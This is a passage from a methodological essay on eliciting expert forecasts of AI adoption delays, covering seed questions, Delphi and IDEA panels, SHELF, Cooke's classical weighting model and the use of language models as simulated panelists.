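For current AI, the best official series for following adoption from month to month is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which regularly asks firms whether they use AI. However, it counts firms rather than work. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write its newsletter counts the same as an insurer that uses AI to run its claims department, so the share of firms using AI could reach 90% while AI did a small part of the country's work. The dossier should also reproduce the survey's exact wording, because a question about using AI to produce goods and services would miss a firm that uses it only for bookkeeping.

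Dates set in legislation can change. In 2026 the European Union postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, most of which had been due to apply that August. The effect of such a postponement on adoption is unclear, because some companies will deploy AI sooner if they can put off the paperwork, while others will wait until they know the final rules. The dossier should also include laws that took effect on time, or experts may conclude from one memorable example that deadlines are usually postponed.

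Regulators can also shorten delays. US power projects that withdrew from the grid connection queue in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in it, compared with 40 months for those that withdrew in 2024. Interconnection.fyi attributes the drop to a Federal Energy Regulatory Commission reform meant to identify unworkable projects earlier.

Any dossier can anchor experts, meaning that they start from a number they have just seen and adjust it too little. If they read "45 years" on the first page, their estimates will probably be longer than if they read "18 months". Showing several past cases with very different durations should reduce this effect but won't remove it.

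### How well experts have forecast technology

Experts with good data can still be wrong, and some of the clearest evidence of how comes from energy research. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked forecasts from various earlier years against actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from structured elicitations, and the others came from four statistical models. The models were based on Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, and Moore's law, under which it falls by a fixed percentage each year.

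CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six technologies compared as nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser, a device that uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The models' ranges from the 5% to the 95% quantile contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to it for five of the six technologies. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* explains that the forecasts were also too high for five of the six.

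Meng and colleagues do not claim that models beat experts in general. They could compare only a few technologies over at most ten years, and some of the experts' ranges did contain the actual cost. The technologies are also related, so a single change in climate policy could have thrown off several forecasts at once. But the experts' overconfidence fits a wider pattern. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that retrospective reviews often find that actual values fell outside experts' ranges too frequently.

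Expert forecasts of battery prices, for example, have been too cautious. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks, which point to battery packs costing around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Prices had fallen to that level by 2024.

All these results concern costs, so they don't show that experts also overestimate delays. Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper* reports that renewable energy costs fell faster than experts had forecast, but adoption lagged because of climate politics and opposition from established energy companies. An expert could overestimate the price of a solar panel and still underestimate how long a county will take to approve the solar farm. So there is no good reason to shorten everyone's estimated delays in advance. Overconfidence seems more likely to carry over from costs to delays,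 since a range can be too narrow whatever it measures.

The Quartz article also explains why the cost forecasts were cautious. Gambhir, an expert it interviews, says that forecasters "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years. With AI, which answer is embarrassing depends on the expert's peers, so an engineer at an AI company may not want to say 30 years and one at a utility may not want to say two.

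### When to use records instead

The success of simple models is a reason to use statistics wherever the record is long enough. *How predictable is technological progress?* points out that an analyst can test a statistical method on many past technologies to learn how large its errors usually are, which is very hard to do with expert opinion. Long enough records exist for grid waits, but for emerging technologies, as CMCC notes, experts are often the only source.

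An analyst can combine expert opinion with the historical record by comparing the experts' forecasts with a simple extrapolation. If their forecasts of next year's wait for a grid connection are no better than assuming it will equal this year's, the record should count for more than their opinions on that part of the delay.

Another possibility is to ask experts about things they can judge now and take the forecast from past data. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex a technology's design was and how much customisation it needed. They then matched these ratings to the rates at which the costs of similar technologies had fallen. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected cost range overlapped with actual costs.

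A similar method might work for estimating adoption delays. Operations managers could rate how many computer systems an AI claims handler must connect to and how many departments must approve it, and the analyst could look up how long earlier software projects with similar ratings took. The evidence for this method comes from only three energy technologies, so the analyst should test it on finished projects before relying on it to estimate delays.

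### What makes a good seed question

The energy studies could measure overconfidence because the true costs eventually became known. Seed questions make it possible to measure a friction panel's overconfidence without the long wait. A seed question is relevant if it requires the same kind of judgment as the target question. For example, a grid engineer might be asked how long a group of projects took to get power. The price of wind turbines would be a poor seed for her, even though it also concerns electricity, because she could understand prices well without being good at judging construction schedules.

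Experts must not be able to recall or look up the answer to a seed question. If an analyst asks how long the average wait for a transformer was in 2024, an engineer who remembers the published figure of 120 weeks could give 118, 120 and 122 weeks as her quantiles. She would look accurate and precise, and a method that weights experts by their results on seed questions would give her great influence over the remote-work question, where she has no answer to remember.

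The analyst can prevent experts from looking up the answers to seed questions by asking about a figure that will appear within a few months, or one the analyst has calculated from raw records that nobody has summarised in that form. Asking for obscure published facts is less reliable, because experts who answer at home can find them with a search engine or an AI assistant. But the questions should not be so obscure that expertise doesn't help. If a grid engineer can only guess, her answer still shows whether she knows how little she knows, but not whether she knows more than anyone else.

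Here are ten sample test questions for a study in January 2027. Experts would give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each.

| Class | Seed question | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Buildout | When US power plants begin operating in the first half of 2027, what will be the median number of years since they joined the grid queue? | The next half-year review from Interconnection.fyi |
| Buildout | Of the 1,319 projects that left US grid queues in the first half of 2026, what percentage had waited more than three years? | The analyst's count from queue records |
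| Buildout | At US data centres where site work began in 2023, what was the median number of months until the first sign of live electrical load? | The analyst's calculation from the database of Epoch AI |
| Buildout | At the last ten car plants to open in the United States, what was the median number of months from groundbreaking to the first finished car? | Company announcements and local permits |
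| Adoption | By how many percentage points will the share of US firms using AI change between February and August 2027? | The Census Bureau's survey |
| Adoption | How many months did the share of Ohio doctors who prescribe electronically take to rise from 20% to 60%? | State records of electronic prescribing |
| Adoption | Of the US hospitals that ordered a new patient-records system in 2022, what percentage used it in every department within two years? | A supplier's unpublished records |
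| Regulation | Of the rules that the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed in 2022, what percentage were final within two years? | The analyst's count from the *Federal Register* |
| Regulation | Of the AI bills that US state legislators introduced in 2025 and that became law, what was the median number of days from introduction to signature? | State legislative records |
| Regulation | Of the EU regulations from 2016 to 2020 that gave companies a later starting date for new duties, what percentage had that date postponed? | The analyst's count from the EU's *Official Journal* |

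The last question tests whether the panel knows how often the EU changes such dates, which the 2026 postponement alone cannot show. The Ohio question covers a process that took years, which matters because a panel could be good at forecasting the next six months but poor at judging slow change. Before sending out any of these questions, the analyst should confirm that the records exist and work out the past answers.

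The answers to the seed questions should also depend on different causes. If three answers depend on whether one grid operator changes its rules, an expert who misjudges that change will get all three wrong, so the three questions test little more than one would.

Ten seed questions split across three classes leave only three or four for each, which is too few to separate skill from luck. An expert whose 5% to 95% ranges contain the truth only half the time still has a one-in-eight chance of being right on all three of three independent questions. With ten questions, that chance falls to about one in a thousand, so a real study should write at least ten for each class.

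## Running a Delphi panel

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s, and Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published an early experiment in 1963. The method is slow and expensive because experts answer privately over repeated rounds. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) estimate that a typical three-round study takes three to four months and that experts may each charge several hundred dollars an hour.

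### From the first answer to the last

In the first round of a study on remote work, each expert would read the question, its definitions and the dossier, then give the probabilities of "never" and "already", three quantiles and a few sentences of reasons. A facilitator would collect the answers and check for slips, such as a 5% quantile above the 95% one. Everyone would then receive a chart of all the estimates without names, and the main arguments for a short delay and for a long one. In the second round, the experts would answer again in private and could keep their first answers.

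The arguments matter more than the chart. Suppose a grid engineer gives a median of 4 years, then reads an anonymous comment that state regulators would want to review automated claims systems before insurers relied on them. If she hadn't thought of this, she has a good reason to raise her estimate. But if she moved to 6 just to be on the safe side after seeing that the panel's median was 8, the panel would look more united even though nobody had learned anything. The analyst can tell these cases apart by asking experts what changed their minds.

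The chart should also show the probability that the change never happens separately from the durations. Otherwise, an expert who gives a 30% chance of "never", but expects the change within three years if it happens at all, will look like the panel's most optimistic member.

Lorenz and Fritz describe Delphi studies as continuing until the estimates converge. This is a poor stopping rule for a friction study, because tired experts can agree just to finish. It is better to announce two rounds at the start and add a third only for questions that the experts interpreted differently.

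Many of the people invited to a panel will not finish it. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports that 305 people were invited to a study of the Great Barrier Reef, 76 answered the first round and 58 answered the second. At that rate, an analyst who wants 15 experts to finish should invite about 80. If the people who leave between rounds are mostly those with unusual estimates, the range will narrow even if nobody changes their mind. The analyst should therefore compare the two rounds using only the experts who answered both.

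### What anonymity can and cannot do

In an open meeting, a junior permit officer might defer to a utility's chief executive about permits, although she handles applications every day and he does not. Someone who has defended a number in front of colleagues may also be too embarrassed to change it. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) recommends leaving names off charts of the estimates so that seniority and reputation do not affect how experts judge them. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, a study of emerging issues in biological engineering, kept scores anonymous in both rounds to limit peer pressure.

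Anonymity doesn't correct errors that experts share because they rely on the same sources. Experts also still see the panel's median, which can anchor everyone's second answer. On a small panel, people may recognise one another anyway. If only one member makes transformers, the rest will guess who wrote the comment about transformer orders, so the facilitator may need to reword such comments before passing them on.

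### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It is a variant of Delphi in which experts talk to each other directly:

1. Each expert investigates the question alone and gives a private estimate.
2. The experts discuss the anonymous estimates and the reasons for them in person, by video or by email.
3. Each expert gives a second private estimate.
4. The analyst combines the second estimates mathematically.

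The discussion is for sharing evidence and clearing up misunderstandings, and the experts don't have to agree. Jiang and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 experts and estimate two weeks to four months of preparation, followed by two to six weeks for the elicitation. In their experience with clinical trials, 15 minutes is generally enough to discuss two quantities. A question that involves law, management and power supply would probably need longer.

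IDEA normally uses a four-step question. For the running example, it would be:

1. What is the lowest plausible number of years?
2. What is the highest plausible number of years?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest values?

Hemming and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were less overconfident when they had to choose their own confidence level. To make the ranges comparable, the analyst then converts them all to the same level, such as 80%:

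lower limit = best estimate − (best estimate − lowest value) × 80% ÷ stated confidence

upper limit = best estimate + (highest value − best estimate) × 80% ÷ stated confidence

If an expert gives a low estimate of 3 years, a high estimate of 20 and a best guess of 8, and is 60% confident in that range, her 80% range runs from 1.3 to 24 years. She sees the converted range before the second round and can change it if it doesn't reflect her beliefs.

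These four answers do not fully describe a probability distribution, because they don't specify how the remaining 20% divides between very short and very long delays, or whether the best estimate is a median or the most likely value. Hemming and colleagues warn that such answers may not suit the scoring rules in Cooke's classical model. Researchers who need 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for a friction study could use the four steps as a warm-up and then ask for the quantiles directly.

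### SHELF

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, a facilitator brings the experts together to agree on a single distribution. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, describe the steps:

1. The facilitator teaches the experts the necessary probability, using a practice problem.
2. The experts declare their interests, their expertise and the evidence they are relying on.
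3. Each expert privately gives a minimum, a maximum, a median, and 25% and 75% quantiles.
4. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers, and the group discusses why the curves differ.
5. The group agrees on the distribution that a "rational impartial observer" would hold after hearing the whole discussion.
6. The facilitator explains what this distribution implies, for example a one-in-ten chance of a delay over 15 years, and the group adjusts it if that seems wrong.

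The imaginary observer makes agreement easier because nobody has to give up a personal opinion. If the group still cannot agree, it can produce two distributions, which the analyst uses separately or combines mathematically. Panelists could easily disagree this way about frictions. If half the panel estimates 20 years because they expect Congress to reserve many jobs for people, and the other half estimates 4 years because they expect no such law, a compromise of 10 years would not match what either half expects.

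SHELF suits a narrow question that draws on several people's knowledge, such as how long a large new data centre will wait for power. A utility engineer knows the queue, a supplier knows the transformers and a county official knows the permits, but none of them could give a good distribution alone. IDEA fits the remote-work question as a whole better, because the panel will be large and scattered and the analyst needs to see how much its members disagree. A traditional written Delphi study is useful when experts would not speak freely in front of each other, for instance because they work for competing companies.

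Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with equal-weighted and performance-weighted averages of individual answers. The experts were helping to plan a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease and also answered questions whose answers the organisers already knew. All three methods did better than the individual experts, and SHELF did best. This was a single elicitation on one medical topic, and a different facilitator or group might have produced a different ranking.

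### Does a second round improve accuracy?

Testing this requires questions whose answers become known after the experts have finished. The Great Barrier Reef study had 14 such questions, on subjects such as water temperature, coral bleaching and the number of coral-eating starfish. Hemming and colleagues randomly divided the 76 participants into eight groups. They gave each group its own anonymous feedback and ten days of discussion by email, and collected the second estimates within five weeks of the start. They could check 13 of the answers, but not the one about stranded turtles, because the method of counting them changed during the study.

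Group averages almost always beat individual estimates, and Hemming and colleagues report that the discussion and second round improved both. In the comments, one participant who had estimated 60 starfish for each two-minute survey tow at a particular reef noticed a mistake and corrected the estimate to 0.6. Another had misremembered where the reef was and lowered an estimate to 4. The true figure was 0.14, so both revised estimates were closer but still too high.

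A friction panel would probably benefit in the same way, because people can misread "half of the remote work" as easily as they can mistake the location of a reef. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the discussion, because every group had one and there was no comparison group whose members reconsidered their estimates alone. Hemming and colleagues also note that revisions did not always make estimates more accurate. Their questions concerned only the next few months.

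Some further evidence favours IDEA. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* mentions early studies in which IDEA performed well relative to prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that IDEA has helped groups predict accurately which research findings other scientists could reproduce, though people who developed IDEA wrote that article. None of this evidence tests estimates of decade-long delays.

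### When a panel agrees and is wrong

Suppose five experts give these medians for the running example (the numbers are invented):

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D | Expert E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 3 years | 5 years | 8 years | 14 years | 25 years |
| Second round | 6 years | 7 years | 8 years | 10 years | 12 years |

The middle estimate is 8 years in both rounds, but the range has shrunk from 22 years to 6. The panel has learned something if expert E moved because someone showed that his comparison with electric motors was mistaken. But if he moved because he was the odd one out, the panel has lost the only estimate that allowed for a 20-year delay.

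The analyst can investigate this by taking some of the seed questions through both rounds. Once the answers are known, the analyst can check whether the second-round medians were closer to the truth and whether the narrower ranges still contained it. If the second-round ranges missed more often, the analyst should distrust the panel's agreement on remote work too. Any weights based on individual performance should use the first-round answers, since the later ones contain other people's knowledge. It also makes sense to publish both rounds so that readers can see how much the panelists disagreed at first.

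### A Delphi study of AI and ransomware

The nearest application to AI estimates risk rather than friction. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, published a general method and a study that applies it to cybercrime. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) breaks a risk into the number of attackers, the number of attacks each attempts, the probability that each step of an attack succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. The researchers first use past incidents to estimate these values for a world without AI, then ask experts how AI of a given ability would change them.

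Analysts can describe an AI's ability to the panel by naming the hardest task it can solve in a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. For example, they might ask how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain type of malware if it had full access to a language model that could solve a particular coding task but mostly failed at harder ones. "Solve" means succeeding more than nine times out of ten. Experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the analysts interpolate between their answers. When a new AI system comes out, the analysts can convert its benchmark score into an estimate of risk without another panel.

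Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried this on ransomware attacks against small businesses. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they invited took part, again about one in five. The experts followed the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters led the discussion between the rounds. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, giving 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons, and then review them all in a second round. Murray and colleagues say one such model can take up to a month of part-time work.

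The experts agreed much more about probabilities than about quantities without an upper limit, such as the number of attackers. Their disagreement about those quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This matters for frictions because a delay in years also has no upper limit, and the AI in the running example is far more capable than any the experts have worked with.

The experts also differed in how consistently they gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's. Someone whose best guess is far from everyone else's has a reason to be less certain, so unusual guesses should come with wide ranges. For each expert, Murray and colleagues calculated the correlation between distance from the group and width of range, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlations were between 0.08 and 0.8, with an average of 0.38. A friction analyst could use the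 same calculation to decide whom to ask about their ranges during the discussion, though it doesn't measure calibration, since the whole group could be wrong.

Even careful experts overlooked information. One estimated AI-assisted crime at a third of the figure supplied for crime without AI. However, when Murray and colleagues tested an expert reviewer by secretly changing three of twelve background probabilities and the accompanying reasons, the reviewer objected to all three. This test would be worth running on a friction dossier before the panel receives it, provided the analyst corrects the figures afterwards.

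### Language models as panel members

Murray and colleagues also put the ransomware questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, asking it to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. They used only one round because a second had not noticeably improved the estimates in a trial. The simulated panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences accumulated through the risk model, so the human estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

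Nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth. Agreement with humans is also a weak test, because human panels can disagree with each other. Lorenz and Fritz looked at an earlier study in which two groups of experts had estimated the same probabilities of malware development, and found that the groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. A panel simulated with GPT-5.1 differed from one of the groups by only 5 points. (Fritz was also a co-author of the ransomware study, so this is not a fully independent check.)

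Lorenz and Fritz tested language models on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's success rate on a security benchmark and had the models estimate it from the results of other systems. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean of the other systems. But the ranges they gave contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. This task is much easier than estimating friction, because the models could see results from very similar cases.

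The models did worse when they had to extrapolate. Lorenz and Fritz used language models to repeat a study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 with strong warming, the models' medians were around 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Estimating the delay in the running example requires this kind of extrapolation, so there is little reason to trust a simulated panel's number. Newer models may do better than these 2025 ones, but an analyst would need to test that on seed questions whose answers are not yet public, since a model may have memorised published answers.

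Simulated panels also exaggerate agreement. When Lorenz and Fritz ran the ransomware questions with several personas on the same model, the answers differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points before feedback and only 0.5 after. When they ran the same persona on different models, the answers differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after. Five personas on one model should therefore count as one opinion, and differences between models are a better guide to uncertainty than differences between personas.

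The most convincing use for language models is testing a panel's questions. In the ransomware study, the background sheet gave the share of victims who pay (30%) and the average payment among those who do ($550,000). Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two, although the question was only about the payment. Their written reasoning revealed the mistake, and after Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median at every level. A friction analyst could find similar ambiguities in an afternoon, before taking up any expert's time.

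Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered human specialists the most valid source of estimates, but scarce, and thought simulated experts might supplement or replace them. For estimating frictions, simulated experts seem better as a supplement. The analyst should report any simulated estimates separately and leave them out of the panel's average.

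### From benchmark tasks to years of delay

Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse risks that build up through a chain of effects, such as labour market disruption. Automating remote work could set off such a chain, since one insurer's success with AI would encourage its competitors, and the resulting layoffs could lead to new laws that slow everyone down. These effects would be hard to capture by estimating each step separately and combining the results, so the panel should also estimate the whole delay directly.

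This way of linking estimates to AI ability would still be useful. The remote-work question assumes AI goes from doing 80% of remote work to all of it within a year, but a takeoff model produces many possible speeds. The analyst could ask experts to estimate the delay if this step takes one, three or ten years. If an expert's medians were 8, 10 and 14 years, the median for a simulation in which the step takes two years would be about 9 years. Three speeds are probably enough, given how much work 50 estimates required.

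The facilitator should ask experts to explain answers that seem inconsistent before treating them as mistakes. An expert might reasonably expect frictions to cause a longer delay when AI improves faster, because sudden job losses could provoke a restrictive law. The ransomware study needed less care on this point because its more capable AI could do everything the less capable one could, so it made no sense for an expert to expect less help from it.

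## Weighting experts with Cooke's classical model

Once a panel has answered, the analyst has to decide how much each expert's distribution should count. Equal weights are the simplest choice, but they give someone whose ranges are always too narrow as much influence as someone whose ranges are about right. Experts can also be weighted by reputation, but Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) note in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* that critics fault citation-based weights for often excluding people from industry. On a friction panel, such weights would favour a professor who writes about electricity over the engineer who schedules grid connections.

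Cooke's classical model weights experts by their performance on seed questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) list volcanic hazards, civil aviation safety and public health among its uses, and it guided decisions on Montserrat during the eruption that began there in 1995. Dong and colleagues used the same scoring method to weight eight industry experts on the flow of steel through the US economy, then fed the combined distributions into a model. The plan is to feed the combined friction estimates into a model too.

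### The calibration score

For every seed question, each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible answers into four bins (Cooke 2016, *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*). If an expert's probabilities are right, 5% of the true answers should fall in her lowest bin, 45% in each of the two middle bins, and 5% in the highest.

When the true answers are available, the analyst counts how many fell into each bin and measures how far these shares are from the expected ones:

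relative information = sum over the four bins of: actual share × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

test statistic = 2 × number of seed questions × relative information

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and an empty bin adds zero. A perfect match gives a statistic of zero, and larger values mean a worse match. The analyst then uses the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom to find roughly how often a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. That probability, the p-value, is the expert's calibration score.

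Suppose two new invented experts, A and B, each answer ten seed questions:

| | Below 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% quantile | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

B is overconfident. Six of the ten answers fell outside his ranges, when he should have expected about one. His two outer bins contribute 0.6 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.05), or 1.075, and his two inner bins contribute 0.4 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.45), or −0.324. The total is 0.751, and multiplying it by 20 gives 15.0. Only about two in a thousand perfectly calibrated experts would do this badly. A's 0.83 is the highest score anyone can get on ten questions, because the number of answers in each bin must be a whole number.

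If one of the three answers above B's 95% quantile had fallen inside his range, his score would have been 0.014, almost eight times as high. A single badly worded question can therefore greatly change an expert's weight.

The score also depends on the number of questions. With the same shares in each bin, an expert who answers 30 questions gets a lower score than one who answers 10, because there is more evidence of the mismatch. If the lawyers on a friction panel answer 15 questions and the engineers answer 10, Cooke's solution is to use 10 in the formula for everyone.

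### The information score

If experts were scored only on calibration, they could do well by being vague. An expert whose ranges were so wide that they contained all ten answers, with five on each side of the median, would still get a calibration score of 0.55. The analyst therefore also calculates an information score, which measures how narrow an expert's distributions are compared with a flat background distribution.

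For the seed question about how many months new car plants took to open, for example, the analyst first finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, say 5 to 55 months, and extends it by 10% of its width at each end. The background distribution spreads probability evenly over the resulting 0 to 60 months. An expert's information on this question is:

information = sum over the four bins of: probability × ln(probability ÷ share of the 60 months that the bin covers)

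If expert A's quantiles for a question are 12, 24 and 48 months, her information is 0.28. If expert B's are 16, 24 and 42, his information is 0.56, although his range is only about a quarter narrower. An expert's information score is the average of these values over all the seed questions, and it doesn't depend on whether the expert was right.

The choice of background distribution matters when answers could differ by a factor of a hundred, as they might for the time it takes to change a rule. The analyst can then make the background uniform on the logarithm of the duration, so that the range from one to two years gets as much weight as the range from ten to twenty. The analyst must use the same background for every expert on a given question.

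### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores:

weight ∝ calibration score × information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off

If B's information score is twice A's on average, as it was for the car plants, A's product is 0.83 × 0.28 = 0.23 and B's is 0.0018 × 0.56 = 0.001, so A gets 99.6% of the weight. B would need about 460 times A's information score to match A's weight. Cooke intends calibration to dominate, so that information mainly separates experts who are about equally well calibrated.

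The panel's answer to a target question is then a linear pool, which is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Suppose B gives 3, 4 and 5 years as his quantiles for the remote-work delay. His answer would contribute 45 percentage points to the panel's probability that the delay is between 3 and 5 years if the experts were weighted equally, but less than half a point with performance weights.

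To choose the cut-off, the analyst tries different values and scores the panel's combined distribution on the seed questions each time, as if it were another expert. The analyst keeps the cut-off that gives the highest product of calibration and information. Cooke requires some cut-off so that, over many questions, experts can maximise their expected scores only by stating what they believe. He adds that experts who lose their weight at this step may still have good scores, but their knowledge may add little to what a smaller group has already provided.

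That smaller group is often one person. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies, and in 12 of them a version of the optimised weights only reproduced the best expert's answers. This would be a problem for a friction study, because its estimate of how long legislation will take could come entirely from an engineer who did best on the seed questions.

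One solution is to calculate separate weights for questions about regulation, adoption and buildout, using seed questions on the same topic. Another is to use what Cooke calls item weights, which use an expert's information score on each question instead of her average score. An engineer who knows little about legislation can then reduce her influence on legislative questions by giving a wide range.

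For the remote-work question as a whole, setting the cut-off to zero is probably safer. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports simulations in which weights without a cut-off reduced the error on new questions by 16% to 19% compared with equal weights. Weights with an optimised cut-off did between 6% better and 1% worse than equal weights. The simulated experts were simpler than real ones, but the result is plausible because a cut-off chosen to fit ten or twenty answers can also fit chance patterns in them.

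### How performance weights compare with equal weights

By 2006, analysts had completed 45 professionally commissioned studies using the classical model. Cooke and Goossens published the data in 2008 and found that performance weights did better than equal weights on the seed questions. Cooke's supplement lists the combined scores (calibration times information) for 21 of these studies, and performance weights score higher in every one. Some leads are large, such as 0.63 against 0.0009 in a study of real estate, but the two methods nearly tied in a study of soil.

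The early studies had between 4 and 77 experts and between 5 and 55 seed questions. The 33 later studies that Colson and Cooke examined, dating from 2006 to March 2015, are generally better run and documented. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 32 of the 33, and their typical score was about 3.4 times as high. Individual experts did much worse, and fewer than a third of those in these studies were statistically accurate (Colson and Cooke 2018, *Expert elicitation*).

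But this comparison uses the same questions to set the weights and to judge them, which gives performance weights an unfair advantage. The ideal test would use the target questions, but their answers rarely become known. Colson and Cooke therefore calculated the weights from 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20%. They repeated this for every possible split and averaged the results. A study with ten seed questions has 45 splits, and each tests the weights on only two questions.

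Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of this happening in at least 26 studies would be 0.001. But the typical advantage of performance weights shrank to a factor of 1.4, and it varied widely. Performance weights scored about 7.5 times as high as equal weights in a study of errors by flight crews, but less than half as high in a study of surgical procedures.

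The performance-weighted distributions did better than the equal-weighted ones because they were narrower. Their information score was twice as high, but their calibration score was only about three quarters as high. This trade-off may suit someone who needs a precise estimate, but it is less attractive for a takeoff model, where a range that is too narrow can leave out a small chance of a 30-year delay.

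Justin Eggstaff and colleagues had earlier tested every possible split of the seed questions in 62 studies, including very small and very large training sets. Colson and Cooke report that performance weights won in 45 of the 62. After removing overlapping studies and those that Eggstaff's team had divided into parts, Colson and Cooke combined the two sets of results and counted 54 wins in 73 studies. The probability of such a result by chance would be about one in 40,000.

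Colson and Cooke also looked for features that predict when performance weights will do well on new questions. The best expert's calibration mattered most, while the number of experts and the number of seed questions made no clear difference. If nobody on a friction panel judges delays well, weighting can't make up for it.

### Clemen's objections

Robert Clemen first raised the problem of testing weights on the same questions used to set them. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, too few to rule out chance. In Williams and colleagues' summary of his finding, performance weights gave more informative but less well calibrated distributions than equal weights. Colson and Cooke found the same pattern in a larger test, which supports this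 part of his criticism.

Cooke objects that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. He imagines two experts, one who gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and one who gives it 20%. After five heads and five tails they have done equally well, so they get equal weights and their average is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert seems to have done four times as well as the second. The new weighted average is 68% for heads, which leaves only 32% for the removed tail. Removing a head causes the opposite error.

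This is a good objection, because the lopsided weights here always favour whoever was wrong about the missing toss. On a fresh toss of a fair coin, they would help as often as they hurt. Holding back 20% of the questions probably creates some of the same bias, so the 26 wins in 33 studies are more impressive.

Another criticism is that these tests judge the method by its combined score, the same measure the analyst uses to choose the weights. Clemen suggested checking instead which weighting gives a median closer to the true value. In Eggstaff and colleagues' tests, the performance-weighted median was closer than the equal-weighted one in 74% of 75 million predictions.

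That largely answers the charge for medians. However, the 75 million predictions aren't independent evidence, because they all come from rearranging the seed questions of 62 studies. They also don't test the ends of the ranges. Colson and Cooke point out that the method's goal is to describe uncertainty well, not to produce accurate medians.

Other critics prefer to score each answer separately and add up the scores. Cooke argues against this with another coin example. An expert who gives every toss a 50% chance of heads gets the same total score after 100 heads as after 50 heads and 50 tails, although 100 heads shows that something is wrong. One expert's total doesn't reveal the problem, but a comparison between experts would, because a rival who had said 90% would have scored much better after 100 heads.

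Independent researchers have tested the method, with mixed results. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights when they analysed 28 studies, but no significant difference when they later analysed 40. Cooke replies that many of their scores don't match the published ones, and that he couldn't identify six of the 28 studies. He also reports an error in how Flandoli and colleagues chose the cut-off. These look like real mistakes, but Cooke created the classical model and co-wrote the largest favourable comparison. A comparison by researchers with no stake in the method, using code that both sides have checked, would be more convincing.

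Clemen also thought that the method probably needs more than ten seed questions. According to Williams and colleagues' summary, Bolger and Rowe calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments. The method can work with far fewer when the differences are as large as the one between A and B, but smaller differences are hard to detect. When Calleo simulated experts with 30 independent seed questions, those whose ranges were half as wide as they should be scored below 0.05 in 96% of cases, compared with only 23% for those whose ranges were 80% of the right width.

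### Seed questions that share a cause

All these calculations treat the seed questions as independent, but questions about frictions often won't be. Suppose an analyst asks about transformer deliveries in five regions, grid connections in three and data-centre completions in two, all during the same power shortage. If the shortage is worse than anyone expected, all ten delays will probably be longer than the experts' medians. An expert who gave the right probability for each delay could still score badly on the whole set, because one surprise affected every answer.

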